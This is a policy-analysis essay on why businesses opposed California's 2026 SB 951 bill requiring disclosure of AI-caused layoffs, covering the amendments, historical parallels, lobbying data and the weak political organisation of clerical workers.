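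Richmond's chart of exposed jobs includes bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers, and Richmond notes that some administrative jobs are more vulnerable than their exposure scores suggest. For high-risk jobs, Richmond recommends early warning systems, retraining and help moving to new work. Richmond doesn't mention that most of these clerks are women, or ask whether a retraining course would fit around childcare.

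### How much the proposals cost the companies

The companies' defenders point out that they have said things most businesses would avoid. OpenAI warns that the gains from AI could concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI". Amodei says he has talked about job losses to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt, and he wrote in June that early government action was at least a year behind the technology. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* praises OpenAI's paper as more ambitious than anything governments have produced, but accepts that readers should be wary of the company's motives. Forecasts of mass job loss may also have worked against the companies' interests, since they support the case for taxes like those proposed by Sanders and Casar.

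Sceptics reply that the same forecasts help sell the product, because an AI that can replace half of junior office staff is worth a great deal to employers and investors. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) sees OpenAI's paper as promotion by a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism". At the time, OpenAI was pressing for a ban on state AI laws, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

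The two readings fit different parts of the record. The companies' forecasts and funds are hard to dismiss as empty, since Anthropic has promised $350 million and would accept a legal duty to report on its own effects. The sceptics have the better case on taxes, because Anthropic has put off choosing any until unemployment reaches a record high, and OpenAI says the public is free to reject the ones it suggested. Endorsing a bill would be a better test of how much the companies are willing to pay. They will have another chance to do so in the new year, when sponsors will have to reintroduce the current jobs bills.

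## Why businesses oppose binding measures

In 2026 California's legislature considered a bill that would have made employers disclose when AI had replaced their workers. Disclosure costs employers far less than a tax on AI or a limit on automation would. Business groups still opposed the bill from its early hearings until it passed, even after lawmakers had removed most of what employers disliked.

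### What the unions asked for

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, SB 951, and Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced it. Cal/WARN, the state's version of the federal WARN Act, already required employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a workplace of 75 or more, whatever the reason. The unions wanted employers to say when the reason was AI, and wanted the state to hear about jobs that disappear without a layoff.

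Reyes first asked for 90 days' notice whenever 25 people, or a quarter of the workforce if that was fewer, lost their jobs to technology. By late June she had come down to 60 days and 50 workers. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June text would have required employers to describe the tasks that software was taking over and name the type of AI and the company that made or sold it. It counted independent contractors as workers if they had worked for a firm for at least six months of the past year. Employers would also have had to tell the state if they permanently stopped hiring for a role because of AI. Displaced staff at firms with more than 100 workers would have had first claim on other vacancies, and no employer could have dismissed displaced staff during the notice period without good cause.

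Suppose an insurer with 300 staff replaces 60 claims clerks with software and decides never to refill 20 other clerical posts. Under the June text, the 60 clerks would have had first claim on the insurer's other openings, and the state would have learned about all 80 jobs. A clinic that replaced its two receptionists with a voice agent might have had to report only that it had stopped hiring receptionists.

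### The employers' case

In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) put SB 951 and four other AI bills on its list of "cost drivers." It argued that such bills would make the state less affordable and weaken industries that pay for public services (CalChamber, 2026). Employers' more specific objections deserve more attention because some of them were right.

Their best argument was about cause. The June text applied only to layoffs that AI had caused "in whole", and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, pointed out that this would almost never be true. It cited New York, where no employer had blamed AI alone in more than 160 layoff notices. The committee agreed, and Reyes changed the wording to "in whole or in substantial part". This widened the duty, which is probably not what the Leadership Group wanted. A coalition led by CalChamber had already complained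 in April about vague tests of cause, and "substantial" is vaguer than "whole". Employers can fairly criticise either wording, but if no wording would satisfy them, their real objection is to disclosure.

The Leadership Group also argued that the bill burdened employers unevenly. A firm that laid off 50 people because of AI would have had duties that a firm laying off 50 people because of falling sales would not. This is a strong argument against giving first claim on vacancies only to people displaced by AI, since a clerk who loses her job to falling sales needs another one just as badly. But it could equally support giving that right to everyone who is laid off.

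The new right also posed problems for public employers, which fill many posts through competitive examinations and agreed seniority lists. Schools already give laid-off staff 39 months to return to the same kind of job, and the new right might have put other workers ahead of them.

Employers also feared that the bill would slow the adoption of useful software. According to the Senate labour committee's April analysis, they thought the early version would cover routine tools such as payroll automation, even if everyone whose position disappeared moved to another job in the firm. Research on older laws partly supports them. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found that when American states made it easier to sue over unfair dismissal, fewer new businesses opened and productivity fell. Established plants also invested more in equipment, so making dismissal riskier may encourage automation.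 But Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian found that American firms covered by the federal WARN Act became more innovative after it passed, judging by their patents. Requiring notice of layoffs therefore doesn't seem, on its own, to have made companies less innovative, although patents measure invention rather than the adoption of new technology.

### The law the governor signed

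Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. The table compares the June text with the signed text.

| | June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Job cuts that require AI disclosure | Layoffs of 50 or more in 30 days | The same, plus closures and relocations of 100 miles or more |
| Role of AI | The whole cause | The whole cause or a substantial part of it |
| Contractors | Counted after six months | Not counted |
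| Public employers | Named as covered | Not named |
| Ending recruitment for a role | Employer notifies the state | State writes one report by January 2028 |
| Other vacancies | First claim for displaced staff at firms with more than 100 workers | No right |
| Dismissal during the notice period | Only for good cause | No new protection |
| AI product | Type and supplier | Type only |
| Label on the notice | None | "This notice is for a technology displacement" |

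The signed law does not lengthen the notice period, because Cal/WARN already required 60 days for the same layoffs. The insurer's 60 clerks will get the same notice they would have had without the law, with a label at the top and a description of the tasks that software will do. The state will publish quarterly summaries, but it will not learn about the 20 posts that the insurer never refilled. Contractors who processed claims will get no notice.

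The loss of the hiring notice matters most, because reduced hiring explains most of the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that a committee narrowed the notice on 13 August, and by 21 August lawmakers had replaced it with the study. They removed the supplier's name in the last days of August.

Enforcement costs were another reason for the cuts, besides lobbying. The state's labour standards agency expected to spend about $1.5 million in the first year enforcing the bill, mostly on the hiring notice, according to a Senate floor analysis. It expected to need outside AI experts for long investigations into whether a firm had stopped hiring because of AI, which supports the employers' complaint that the duty would have been hard to apply. The governor's 2023 veto of a bill to lengthen Cal/WARN's notice to 90 days may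 also have mattered.

In April the employers' coalition asked for four changes to bring the bill into line with Cal/WARN: 60 days' notice, a threshold of 75 employees, similar notice contents and the exclusion of contractors. By late August it had won nearly all of them, and the bill no longer included the right to claim vacancies. The coalition still opposed the bill, now arguing that it pre-empted a review of Cal/WARN that Newsom had ordered in May and that any new notice duty would attract lawsuits. After the bill passed, the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* described its requirements as burdensome. On the day of the signing, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that CalChamber opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

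### The fight over notice in 1988

American businesses had opposed a similar measure four decades earlier. In 1987 senators proposed a federal law requiring employers to consult workers and give 90 to 180 days' notice of large layoffs, depending on the size of the layoff. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, campaigned against compulsory notice. Congress cut the period to 60 days and dropped the consultation requirement, but the Chamber remained opposed. President Reagan vetoed a trade bill partly because it contained the measure. Congress then passed the notice rule as a separate bill, and he let it become law without his signature.

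Opponents of the 1988 law argued that a struggling company that announced a closure would lose customers and credit, and might then fail when it could have survived. This worry was reasonable, and Congress addressed it by allowing shorter notice when a firm is seeking money that would keep it open. The 1988 law also required notice from employers who had given none, whereas SB 951 as signed only adds information to notices that employers already send.

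In 2003 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that employers had given notice in only about a third of the 2001 layoffs and closures that seemed to be covered by the WARN Act. Because compliance was so weak, the law's record is a poor test of whether it would cause the damage that opponents predicted.

### How much business lobbies on AI

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying records for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles and data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The US Chamber employed the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

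Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%. Unions, universities and campaign groups made up the other 18%.

These figures cover every AI issue, from copyright to data centres' electricity use. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once during the year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. The records therefore show which organisations can afford to lobby Congress on AI, but not how many lobbyists worked on layoffs or what position they took.

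Spending on AI lobbying is also rising. Lobbying firms took almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. The two sources probably count AI lobbying differently, because the 36% rise implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the $37 million that Bloomberg Government called a record at the end of that year. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the biggest spenders in 2026.

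No comparable count exists for SB 951. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, said in a statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) that opponents had spent "millions of dollars" trying to defeat it and the other workplace AI bills that Newsom signed. She gave no breakdown, and her side had campaigned for the bills.

### Measures that business has accepted

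Businesses don't oppose every rule. AB 1979, another California bill of 2026, began as a broad restriction on AI in healthcare. CalChamber told its members in July that it had opposed the bill but became neutral after lawmakers relaxed the oversight requirements and rewrote the liability provisions. The bill became law and requires licensed professionals to keep control of clinical decisions. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, opposed SB 951 but says it supports transparency about AI if the requirements are flexible and clearly defined.

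Business groups have also supported help for displaced workers. In 2015 the US Chamber backed the renewal of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a taxpayer-funded programme, when Congress was considering it alongside a law that made trade agreements easier to pass. Employers wanted that law, and Congress passed it.

Voluntary commitments are easier for businesses to accept than binding ones. The day before Newsom signed SB 951, President Trump said that leading technology executives had agreed to "self-police" AI development, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Several large employers and AI developers also fund the pilot programmes run by Raise US. Employers have sometimes accepted binding limits on AI only after a strike, as the Hollywood studios did in 2023.

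### The costs of displacement fall on others

An employer that automates a clerk's job keeps the savings, while the clerk, her family and the state bear most of the loss. If this explains business opposition, employers are likely to resist measures that shift the cost back to them and accept measures that others pay for.

Unemployment insurance is meant to shift some of the cost of layoffs back to employers, because an employer's tax rate rises when its former staff claim benefits. The effect is weak in California because the state taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, at no more than 6.2%, so an employer pays at most $434 per worker per year. A displaced clerk can draw up to $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700. A firm already at the top rate pays no extra tax when it dismisses another worker.

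Employers have mostly supported measures that others pay for and opposed those that put the cost on them. They supported Trade Adjustment Assistance, which taxpayers funded, and fought the right to claim vacancies, which would have made them find work for people they no longer wanted. But they also opposed the final version of SB 951, which moved almost no cost to them.

### No firm wants to hold back alone

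Competition can push firms to automate more than they would choose together. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas build a model in which each firm keeps the whole saving from replacing a worker, but loses only a small part of the spending that the worker cuts. The rest of the loss falls on other firms. With s for the saving, d for the profit that all firms together lose when one worker is displaced, and N for the number of firms, a simple version is

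gain to the firm that automates = s − d / N

gain to all firms together = s − d

Suppose ten equal firms supply everything that people in a town buy, and each can save $4,000 a year by replacing one clerk with software. The software company and the firms' owners spend their money elsewhere. Each displaced clerk spends $20,000 less in the town, and the firms would have kept 30% of that as profit, so the ten firms lose $6,000 between them, or $600 each. A firm that automates alone gains $3,400. If all ten automate, each saves $4,000 but loses $6,000 from the ten layoffs, leaving it $2,000 worse off. A firm that kept its clerk while the other nine automated would do even worse, losing $5,400.

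With these invented numbers, the firms harm themselves only because the saving is small. If the software saved $10,000 per clerk, every firm would gain $4,000 even after all ten had automated, although the clerks would be no better off. In this example, as in the task model, so-so technologies are the greatest concern. The trap is also weaker in a large economy where displaced workers soon find other jobs, because their spending falls less.

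Firms in this position would be expected to refuse to slow down alone but to welcome a law that binds them all. Anthropic comes closest to this, since it would accept limits on the pace of displacement only if they covered every firm. Trade associations are well placed to ask for such laws, but they have mostly opposed them. The US Chamber opposed mandatory notice of layoffs in 1988, although the rule would bind large employers throughout the country.

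SB 951 is a weaker test of this explanation, because it would not have stopped any firm from automating and would not have applied to firms in Texas. A California rule puts an insurer that competes nationally at a disadvantage, but it has almost no such effect on a clinic with local competitors. The state's hospital association still opposed the bill. Competition explains why voluntary restraint is rare better than it explains opposition to a common rule.

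### Disclosure can end in court

If employers mainly fear lawsuits, they should object most to rules that create evidence against them or let more people sue. They should also object less once the liability is removed. CalChamber's change of position on AB 1979 closely fits that prediction.

In April the employers' coalition warned that SB 951 would reveal trade secrets and relationships with suppliers, and that people with no connection to a company could complain to the state after reading a speculative news story. It also cited a study of California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue over labour violations on the state's behalf. The study found that companies paid about $824 million in 2022–23 to settle such claims in cases that overlapped with layoff notices. This overlap is weak evidence that notices cause lawsuits, because a company in trouble is more likely both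 to lay people off and to have broken labour law.

Employers face a real but uncertain risk under the final law. An insurer that gave no notice to 60 clerks earning $45,000 each could already owe them about $440,000 in back pay, plus up to $30,000 in penalties. The signed text adds no separate penalty for a notice that leaves out AI's role, but it doesn't settle whether a court would treat such a notice as no notice at all. A cautious lawyer would worry about that, and also that a notice naming AI as the cause might become evidence in a discrimination claim if most of the dismissed clerks were women. The committee analyses don't record any employer raising this last concern.

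Fear for a company's reputation explains less of the opposition. Many employers have publicly blamed AI for job cuts but would not do so in an official notice. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that he was cutting about 40% of its staff because AI tools allowed smaller teams. Companies seem more careful when a statement has legal consequences, although if the public claim was exaggerated, leaving AI off the official form is more honest.

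### Employers doubt that AI is to blame

Perhaps businesses sincerely think that AI is not causing many layoffs, or that disclosure wouldn't help anyone. They have grounds for thinking so. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline in junior hiring is due to AI. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly When AI Replaces* (2026) reported in December that a new California tracker had found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from the jobs most exposed to AI. Telling a worker that she was replaced by software also doesn't help her find another job.

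The coalition endorsed the governor's "evidence-based" review, which ordered studies of AI's effects on the labour market, but it opposed the hiring notice, which would have supplied the information that researchers most lack. Employers who doubt that a problem exists should want that information, particularly if they expect it to prove them right. They could reply that poor data are worse than none, since firms would have had to guess why they had stopped recruiting. That would be a good reason to propose simpler questions that don't ask about cause, such as how many posts a firm had left empty and which tasks software now did, but the record of the bill doesn't show the coalition doing so.

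The list of opponents also suggests that many had no strong view about AI. It included landscapers, grocers, apartment owners and the garages that tow cars for the Los Angeles police. Few of their members are likely to lay off 50 people because of AI. Trade groups often join coalitions against new employment rules because each rule may become the starting point for the next. CalChamber's campaign also covered bills on taxes, air quality and competition. Of the 31 bills it had named as cost drivers in 2026, only seven were still alive in July.

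Some resistance to binding measures comes from the dislike of added paperwork that any large employer would have. Counties and the University of California don't earn profits from automation, but they too objected to unclear duties and extra paperwork. The rural counties' association asked lawmakers to remove public agencies from the bill altogether (RCRC's *Bill of the Week* (2026)), and the signed law no longer names them.

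### The workers affected have little political weight

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Organising is even harder for displaced workers, because most don't know in advance that they will lose their jobs. A receptionist who will lose her job in 2028 has no reason to lobby about it in 2026, while CalChamber has permanent staff and a list of bills. If this explanation is right, well-organised workers should win stronger protection than other workers.

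California's other 2026 laws fit this pattern. The California Federation of Labor Unions lists a ban on replacing California State University lecturers with AI, sponsored by the lecturers' union, and a requirement that public school staff be people, sponsored by a teachers' union. A communications workers' union sponsored a law that makes businesses provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request. So a secretary at a public school appears to have protection that a secretary at a private clinic lacks, although they do much the same work. Amendments to SB 951 removed all coverage for contractors and people not yet hired. Permanent employees in large workplaces, the kind of workers unions represent, stayed covered but lost the right to claim vacancies.

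Few clerks have union representation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 9% of office and administrative support workers have been union members in recent years, slightly below the rate for all employees. That figure overstates membership among secretaries and receptionists because the category includes postal workers, who are heavily unionised.

It is harder to establish whether women's lack of power in companies and legislatures makes things worse. Women ran about 11% of the 500 largest American companies in 2025. The best evidence that it does comes from Norway, which required the boards of listed companies to be at least 40% women. David Matsa and Amalia Miller found that the companies affected made fewer workforce cuts afterwards than similar companies without the requirement. The finding concerns layoffs in general, not automation, and the new directors differed from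 the old ones in other ways, such as experience. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies with more women in charge handle the automation of clerical work differently.

The politics of SB 951 suggest that clerks' lack of organisation mattered more in California's legislature than the sex of the people making the decisions, though one bill is thin evidence. Women held nearly half the seats. A woman wrote the bill, women chaired the Senate and Assembly committees that analysed it, and a woman led the unions behind it. Another woman, Jennifer Barrera, led CalChamber's campaign against it. No organisation that speaks specifically for women or for office clerks registered its support, although several of the supporting unions have many female members.
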